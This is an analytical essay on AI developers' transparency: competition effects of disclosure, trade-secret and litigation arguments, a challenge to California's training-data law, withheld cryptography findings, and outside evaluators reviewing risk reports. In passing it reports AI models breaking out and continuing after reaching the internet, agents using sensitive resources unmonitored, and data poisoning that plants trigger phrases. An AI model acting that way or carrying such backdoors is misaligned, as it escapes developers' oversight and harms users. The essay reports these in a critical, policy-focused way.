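Transparency can also weaken competition, because a company's rivals read what it publishes. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a month at a high price. If one secretly offers discounts, it earns 18 a month until the other finds out and cuts its own price, after which both earn 5. The discounter therefore gains 8 each month the discounts stay secret and loses 5 each month afterwards. Over a year, discounting pays if it stays secret for five months, but not if the rival notices after four. Anything that exposes discounts sooner makes firms less willing to offer them, so prices can stay high without any agreement between the firms.

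Denmark's competition authority seems to have accidentally raised concrete prices by publishing them. Concrete makers had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 per cent. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish what customers actually paid, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the published prices for two grades of concrete at 18 production sites in three regions. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

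The details fit the explanation that the firms were watching each other. The first figures came out in April 1994, and by July prices around Aarhus had risen by 20 to 25 per cent. Prices at the four plants there had differed by up to 30 per cent from their average, and ended up within 2 to 4 per cent of it. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

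Albaek and colleagues also considered whether a recovery in construction had raised prices. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level, the plants had plenty of spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The study is weaker because it had no prices from before publication began or from regions where prices were not published. The authority concluded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen, and it stopped publishing actual prices in 1996.

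Evidence from Chile is stronger because the government introduced its policy in stages. From March to July 2012, stations in one group of regions after another had to start posting petrol prices on a public website and updating them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares stations already on the website with those that had yet to join, using data from six cities between 2010 and 2013. Disclosure raised stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price and tax) by about 9 per cent on average.

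The effect on margins varied widely, from a rise of around 12 per cent in the poorest areas to a fall of 4 per cent in the richest. Luco had data from a smartphone app showing where people searched for prices. The website mainly helped stations monitor each other where few people searched, but stations had to compete for searchers where there were many. Luco estimated that the average station made an extra $27,000 in 2013, while a driver who filled up weekly at the cheapest local station instead of a random one would save at least $8 to $38 a year.

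Luco cites other studies that found disclosure lowered prices or margins. When signs showing the prices at nearby petrol stations went up on Italian motorways, margins fell by 20 per cent, perhaps because drivers could hardly avoid seeing the signs. Israeli supermarket prices fell some months after shops had to post them online. But petrol stations in Perth, Australia, took 12 years to learn how to use a disclosure scheme to coordinate their prices, so a short study could miss the harm.

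### Which disclosures work like prices

Developers already publish list prices per token, and this has not kept prices high. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Concrete producers can also coordinate on price much more easily than AI developers, because one firm's 25-megapascal mix is the same as another's and rarely changes, while a model usually stays among the best for its price for only a few months. Still, list prices for Danish concrete were already public, and prices rose after the authority revealed the discounts. The closest equivalent to those discounts in AI would be the prices that large customers negotiate in private.

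| Disclosure | What a customer could do with it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each large customer's discount | Ask for the same terms | Match the discount at once, so that offering it wins no business |
| A planned price rise | Sign a contract early | Raise its own price at the same time |
| Test scores, with overlap | Choose the better model | See how far it has to improve |
| Retirement dates | Plan a move | Offer to help those customers switch |
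| Exclusive data and cloud deals | Judge how secure the developer's supplies are | Look for suppliers that are still free |

Test scores and retirement dates give rivals a reason to compete harder, and most of the information the Index covers is closer to these than to discounts. Release plans are harder to judge. Nine of the 13 companies published some kind of roadmap, which helps customers decide whether to wait for a new model. But a developer that knows its rivals have nothing ready for six months can take its time. People worried about the pace of AI development might welcome the delay, though a competition authority probably would not.

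Energy figures could also reveal a developer's costs, since electricity makes up an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of a data centre's operating costs, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. A frequently updated figure for the energy behind each answer would help rivals estimate how far a developer could cut its price. An annual average would be less useful to rivals but would still let customers compare models. For negotiated prices, an authority could collect the contracts privately and publish an average across all developers. Delaying publication might not be enough on its own, because the Danish figures were already three months old when published.

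Companies can also behave alike by withholding information. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the Index scored all ranked in the middle, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose, and similar companies may face similar incentives. But if each developer withholds a fact only because the others do, a rule requiring all of them to disclose it would remove that reason without putting any one company at a disadvantage.

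## The case for keeping information confidential

Some of developers' reasons for withholding information would remain even if every rival had to publish the same facts. OpenAI gave two in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which left out the model's size, training data, computing power and methods because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In its report for the 2025 Index, Google cited trade secrets, the risk that others would reverse-engineer its models, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a model will learn from it. Companies also worry about lawsuits and the staff time that reporting takes.

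The Index's report on Anthropic describes information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. However, the Index team compiled that report, unlike the one on Google, so "proprietary" may be the team's word rather than Anthropic's.

### What rivals could copy

Research on foundation models costs much more to do than to copy. In 2022, researchers at Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and concluded that the large models of the time were too big for their training data. Their new model, Chinchilla, beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights and had used the same computing power. Rivals could read the paper and apply the result without repeating the experiments. A company that expects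 to lose every such finding to its competitors has less reason to pay for the research.

A model's own output can also help rivals. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team collected this reasoning from a Google model for 1,000 questions and used it to train an existing open-weight model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from customers, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and Google later replaced its models' full reasoning with summaries. The Index has an indicator for this reasoning, so a company can lose a point for withholding it, even though withholding it is a sensible precaution.

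Most indicators cover facts that are much less useful to a rival's engineers. Nobody can build a better model from a developer's policy on deleting user data or a list of its largest government contracts. The names of its five biggest business customers would help a rival's sales team, but not its researchers. The argument that disclosure helps rivals copy a model is strongest for the upstream indicators, especially those on the choice and mixture of training data.

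IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, which shows that a company can gather the information, get its lawyers' approval and publish it. But this is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing the same, because few rivals want to copy IBM's small Granite model. Meta is a closer comparison. In July 2024 it published the size, data volume and training compute of Llama 3.1, one of the most capable models available at the time. But Meta was also giving away the weights, so it had less to protect than a company that sells access to its model.

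Rivals can also learn some technical details without any disclosure. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 by sending queries through the public service. This revealed a basic dimension of each model that OpenAI had not published. The layer is a small part of either model, but its recovery shows that Google's worry about reverse engineering is realistic and that withholding details protects them only partly.

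### What attackers could use

Data poisoning is easier for someone who knows what a developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examines public image datasets. The datasets were lists of web addresses from which each developer had to download the images. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two large datasets. The paper also describes how a vandal could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change.

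These attacks are a good reason to keep a crawler's future schedule secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of data the developer has already collected, since nobody can go back and poison that data. An old list could still help attackers if the company returns to the same sites for its next model, but they may not need it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models of four sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. An attacker could post that many pages around the web and hope that some developer's crawler copied them.

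The details of safeguards are more sensitive. If a company published the exact rules of its filter for questions about biological weapons, an attacker could word requests to get past it. Cryptographers usually reject this kind of secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers publish their designs so that others can find the flaws. AI developers don't yet know how to build filters that meet this standard, so they have a better case for secrecy than cryptographers do.

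Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described how they protect their models from theft. Revealing that two people must approve any copying of the weights, for example, would give a thief little help. These disclosures suggest that some security information is safe to publish, but they don't show how much more would be safe, because each company chose what to leave out.

### What plaintiffs could use

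In February 2023, Meta published a paper listing the sources of training data for its first LLaMA model. One was Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July, three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the list in their complaint. Later that month, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have had other reasons for the change, but other developers could see the legal risk of publishing a detailed list.

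A list like this can help plaintiffs plausibly allege that a company copied their work. If they can't, an American court will dismiss the case before they can demand the company's records. Courts can award $750 to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed, without proof of what the owner lost. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. That was about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. At the maximum rate, damages for the same books would have been $72 billion. Even a company that believes its training was lawful might not want to risk such a verdict.

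Most of this private cost is a transfer rather than a loss to society. Suppose a disclosure leads to a lawsuit in which the developer pays writers 100 and each side spends 10 on lawyers. The developer loses 110, but society loses only the 20 in legal fees, because the writers receive the 100. If the developer broke the law, the payment also gives other developers a reason to buy licences. Hiding the violation would deprive writers of compensation they were owed.

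The argument for secrecy is stronger when the training was lawful, because the legal fees are then wasted and the fear of a huge damages award could deter companies from using material they are entitled to use. A single case can involve both lawful and unlawful conduct. The judge in *Bartz* ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Clearer law or lower penalties would protect lawful training without also hiding the piracy.

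Withholding a list can also prolong litigation. At a hearing in September 2026, plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

### The cost of preparing a report

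Suppose a thorough report takes 2,000 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $300,000. That is 3 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but only about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A small developer has to cover the same topics as a large one, so a uniform rule could protect the biggest companies from new competitors.

The Index results suggest that small developers can manage the work if they want to. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or Meta, were among the top three. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the Index team, and concluded that scores depend heavily on effort. But only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted wrote reports, and small companies that found the work too expensive may have stayed out.

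Much of the work of disclosure is reconstructing old records. A company can easily report a model's data sources and energy use if it recorded them during training, but otherwise it might have to interview engineers who have since left. New rules are therefore less burdensome if they apply only to future models.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the training data for models released since 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them.

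Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no exemption for small companies. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it. A two-person start-up that adapts an open-weight model might therefore have to describe data it has never seen. Courts have yet to decide how far the duty extends to systems built on someone else's model.

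xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It published a limited summary the next day as a precaution. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and the methods it uses to clean them. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could train a better model until its rivals found out. Dataset sizes would help rivals see what they lacked, and cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considered most useful.

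The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can count as property. In its challenge to AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, xAI argues that the right to exclude others is what makes a trade secret property, so forced publication takes the property itself. The ruling in *Monsanto* depended heavily on whether the company could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it gave the data to the government. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that xAI's claim could be stronger because AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed.

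xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The company wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are facts about a product, which deserve a less demanding test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation, supports California on this point. If courts accepted xAI's broader theory, Sokhansanj warns, they could also undermine disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

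On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had not alleged that it used unique datasets or cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge also rejected its argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries the law requires. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, because the state had yet to show that the law went no further than necessary.

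The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of November 28 the court had not published a decision. The trial court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still comply with the law.

In November, the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state's disclosure requirements on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court treated AB 2013 similarly, it might uphold the duty to report a dataset's size but not the duty to explain how the data serves a model's purpose.

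OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names only broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This is of little use to a rival, or to an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks xAI probably has valuable secrets about training data but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. The case will be harder if California demands more detail.

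### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld information because of a more immediate danger. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government, which announced on December 2 that American companies had made such discoveries. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that the government had been referring to their findings and that these were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery private.

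If the companies had published the methods, criminals and hostile states might have been able to read private messages or forge digital signatures before banks and hospitals could replace their software. The companies did disclose the two facts the public needed to know, that the weaknesses existed and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share them. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

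Anthropic had published much more in July, when the risk was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so other researchers could study the work without endangering anyone's data.

The secrecy in December still did harm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting statements unsettled markets. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected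 the mathematics behind its signatures. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent on December 5 but fell back by mid-afternoon.

The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by agreeing on one description of the danger. Whether to name the algorithms is a harder question, because naming them would help companies decide what to replace first but would also show attackers where to look. Independent cryptographers cannot confirm the claim of no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of the flaws is becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. A few outside cryptographers could examine the findings under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusion.

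### Options between secrecy and publication

Many disputes over confidentiality concern how much detail to publish, when, and to whom.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | A partial disclosure | Who would still lack an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Rivals could copy unusual sources | Name the largest sources and group the rest by type | The owner of a small website |
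| Training compute | It reveals how efficient the company's methods are | Give a range now and the exact figure in a year | A researcher measuring this year's progress |
| How testers got past a safeguard | Attackers could repeat the method | Publish the success rate and give the method to a regulator | A customer who wants to rerun the test |
| Names of large customers | Rivals could try to win them over | Publish each industry's share of use | A journalist investigating one contract |

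The European Commission's template for training-data summaries uses aggregation. Developers must name the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and small companies can name fewer. A large newspaper can find out whether a developer used its site, while the obscure sources that xAI wants to protect may stay off the list. But the rule also leaves out a writer with a small personal website.

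Ranges are useful because one exact figure can reveal another. By Epoch AI's formula, for example, a company that publishes its compute and its number of training tokens also reveals the size of its model, if the model is trained on the data once. If the company instead gives its compute as between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and its data as 10 to 30 trillion tokens, the model could have anywhere from 56 billion to 1.7 trillion weights. Governments would still learn the rough scale of the training run without the company revealing much about the design to rivals.

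Delay works well for information that loses its commercial value quickly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on its most strategic papers about generative AI. The US Federal Reserve waits about two years before naming the banks that borrowed from its discount window, so that the borrowing does not frighten their depositors. Security researchers often use a shorter delay. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which also puts pressure on the company to act. A delay does not help a customer who has to choose a model today, and it cannot make instructions for building a weapon safe to publish.

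Companies can also show sensitive material to a small group. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, a court order let the plaintiffs' lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet access. xAI cites the order as evidence that courts treat such data as secret, but the order also shows that a company can let its opponents in court examine the data without giving it to its rivals.

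Another Californian law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety information but lets them redact trade secrets, an allowance that Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the state suspects during that time that the company hid an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, investigators can request the full version.

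## The view that disclosure alone does not hold companies to account

Some scholars doubt that publishing information does much to hold a company to account, because most people who read a system card cannot take the company that wrote it to court. California can do so if its investigators find that a developer hid a bad test result by calling it a trade secret.

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, a company is accountable to people if it has to explain its conduct to them, they can question it and pass judgement, and it may face consequences. A published document provides at most the explanation. Sceptics argue that questioning, judgement and consequences may not follow, because the information may go unread, mislead its readers, leave out what matters most, or reach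 people who can't act on it.

### Unread disclosures

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest attack on disclosure. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) examines the notices that American law requires for loans, medical treatment, insurance and many other decisions. A notice works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, the company explains them clearly, and the customer reads them, understands them and chooses better as a result. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers, companies and customers all usually fail at their part. One notice is often too long and complicated, and even short notices add up to more than anyone has time to read. Lawmakers keep adding them because a notice costs the government little and offends few people. Customers facing an unfamiliar choice mostly want advice rather than data.

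*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part. An article in Lawfare similarly warns that, under state laws on AI, constant banners may lead users to ignore important notices.

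This is a strong argument against expecting patients to protect themselves by reading system cards, but a weaker one against documents for specialists, who can pass on what they learn. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. A day after it came out, a summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), picked out what had changed. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

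### Misleading disclosures

In the BBC's Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness doesn't necessarily reduce deception. People who know that the public will read everything they write may become guarded and evasive. Large amounts of information can also confuse readers who have no way to sort it. To place trust well, people need to be able to question what others tell them and check the answers.

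Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins shows that a company can disclose a fact without describing it fairly. The company published the incidents, but in a letter to Congress it attributed them to a technical misconfiguration and said they were not best understood as "evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration had let the models reach the internet, but it did not explain why they kept going once they were there. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic later retreated from the letter's description. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

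An honest disclosure can still mislead people. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Having to disclose this incentive made them exaggerate more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A developer that admits the limits of its risk report could likewise win more trust than the report deserves.

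### Information without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article about holding algorithms to account. One is that seeing a system is different from understanding it. For example, a nurse could download an open-weight model and still be unable to work out from its billions of numbers why it had dropped a decimal point from a drug dose. Another is that systems change over time. A system card describes a model at release, but the developer may change the filters around it a week later.

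Ananny and Crawford's most important objection is that if nobody has the power to make a company change, publishing its misconduct may only show that the company can get away with it. They suggest looking across the whole system, including the engineers, customers and institutions around the software, to find out who could change it. For the faulty dose, that would mean asking how the developer tested the model, whether the clinic had time to check letters, and whether a regulator could restrict the product.

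The objection is too strong if it means that powerless people gain nothing from information. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki had no authority over the company, yet it promised new disclosure rules the next day. They could embarrass OpenAI in front of customers, politicians and future investors, who had some power over it. But that pressure depends on public attention, and most incidents get much less of it.

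### When disclosure changes decisions

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accept that many disclosure policies fail. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they compared American and international policies to find out why some do better. Successful policies set off a cycle in which people use new information to make different choices, and companies notice and change their products or conduct. They concluded that this happens when the information is "embedded" in decisions that users and companies already make. Users must find the information valuable, understand it, and receive it in time to use it. Companies must be able to see how users respond and have a reason to care.

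The American government's ratings of how easily cars roll over met these conditions fairly well. People choosing a car could compare stars, and carmakers had a reason to build more stable vehicles. The government's colour-coded terrorism alerts failed to meet them, because people who saw the level change from yellow to orange learned that the danger had risen, but not where it was or what to do about it. Fung and his coauthors counted restaurant hygiene grades as a success, but the grades look weaker now that later researchers have found no fall in illness. Mine safety is a better example, because investors were already reading the financial reports that carried the new information.

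OpenAI's 28,000-word card for GPT-6 Astra would take about two hours to read. How well such a card meets the conditions depends on the reader.

| Condition | A clinic manager choosing a model | A specialist in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Is it valuable? | Slightly, unless it gives error rates for medical letters | Yes, if it covers the risks the specialist studies |
| Does it come in time? | Often not, because a software supplier has already chosen the model | Yes for criticism, but usually too late to affect the release |
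| Is it understandable? | Only in parts | Mostly, though it may omit details of the tests |
| Will the developer notice the response? | Rarely, because a lost customer seldom explains why | Yes, if the criticism attracts attention |

The card serves the clinic badly, but a better format could help. Before signing a contract, a hospital group could ask suppliers for a one-page answer on dose errors, with a test method and a date. The group would then have the information when it chose a supplier, and a developer that lost the sale would know why. The specialist would still need the long version to check the one-page answer. Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions therefore favour publishing different documents for different decisions rather than just shorter ones.

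### Who chooses what to leave out

Even a disclosure that people read and use can be selective. Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests and the model fails four. The company publishes accurate results for 20 of the tests, all passes. A reader who assumes these are a fair sample will conclude that failures are rare, and more detail about the same 20 tests would not correct the mistake. An outsider who could see the list of all 40 tests and check the results of 20 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

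Developers' reports differ in what they leave out. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three unusually detailed reports with a published standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, and all three gave few examples of the test material. A common standard makes such gaps easier to spot, although a company may then work towards the standard, as some may with the Index.

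Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in September 2026 Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a document's length does not show how complete it is.

Anthropic publishes some unflattering facts about itself. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers its admissions that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had once let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. But readers cannot tell from these admissions whether they are the worst cases or just the worst that Anthropic was willing to publish.

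### Evaluators inside the company

As a remedy, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with lasting, "employee-like" access. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

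In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research, which hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, explains why access to finished models is not enough. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also can't learn from such a test whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, or how managers respond to a warning.

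Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had started work by October 15. The team's six members had company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese article by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access the same day Amodei did, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

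### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work with less access. In May 2026, it examined an argument in the company's February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. On the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

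The review METR published on October 20 covered a broader danger, that models might pursue goals their developers did not intend and cause severe harm. METR's staff wrote it under the old terms. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the August report but did not have the wider access that began that month, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

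Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several separate reasons for thinking the risk is low: the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, they are unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they did. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

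The reasons for concluding that a model is safe matter because they determine how long the conclusion will hold. If the model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens with each new model.

Some examples in the internal report did not appear in the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have been right to withhold the examples, but people who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR couldn't share the examples, but it could tell readers which way the omission had misled them, which they could not have worked out alone.

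Two weeks later METR published the results of its first work with wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning. This disagreement was more serious than the shared conclusion suggests, because a safety framework is only useful if someone notices when a model reaches its thresholds.

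*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR's companion assessment found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding was awkward for a company two weeks from selling shares to the public. Anthropic let METR publish it but redacted most of the group's best evidence. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

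### Checking the evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties.

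Gyges wrote before METR's reviews in October and November. The criticisms in those reviews count against the suspicion that METR would be lenient with Anthropic, but they don't resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic could still end METR's access after a review it disliked, although doing so would now attract attention.

Evaluators also face pressure when the companies they evaluate pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

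Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other staff repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

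Pollution was easier to audit than a model's goals because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. Checking an AI evaluator's work requires published evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that outside scientists can judge which evaluators are competent only if evaluators explain what evidence they used and how they analysed it. Such explanations would also make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that each evaluation state who the auditors are, what access they had, and who reviewed their findings. METR's October review already included some of this information, and readers know how little evidence METR had because the review described its access.

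### Who can impose consequences

An independent evaluator with full access can establish what a company did, but someone still has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. METR could not have ordered that delay and cannot make Anthropic extend it.

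Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. The comparison leaves out the supervisors' powers to order a bank to change its practices, fine it, and remove its executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether companies racing for customers should be allowed to police themselves. Amodei has since accepted part of this point, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation that would cover both audits and embedded evaluators.

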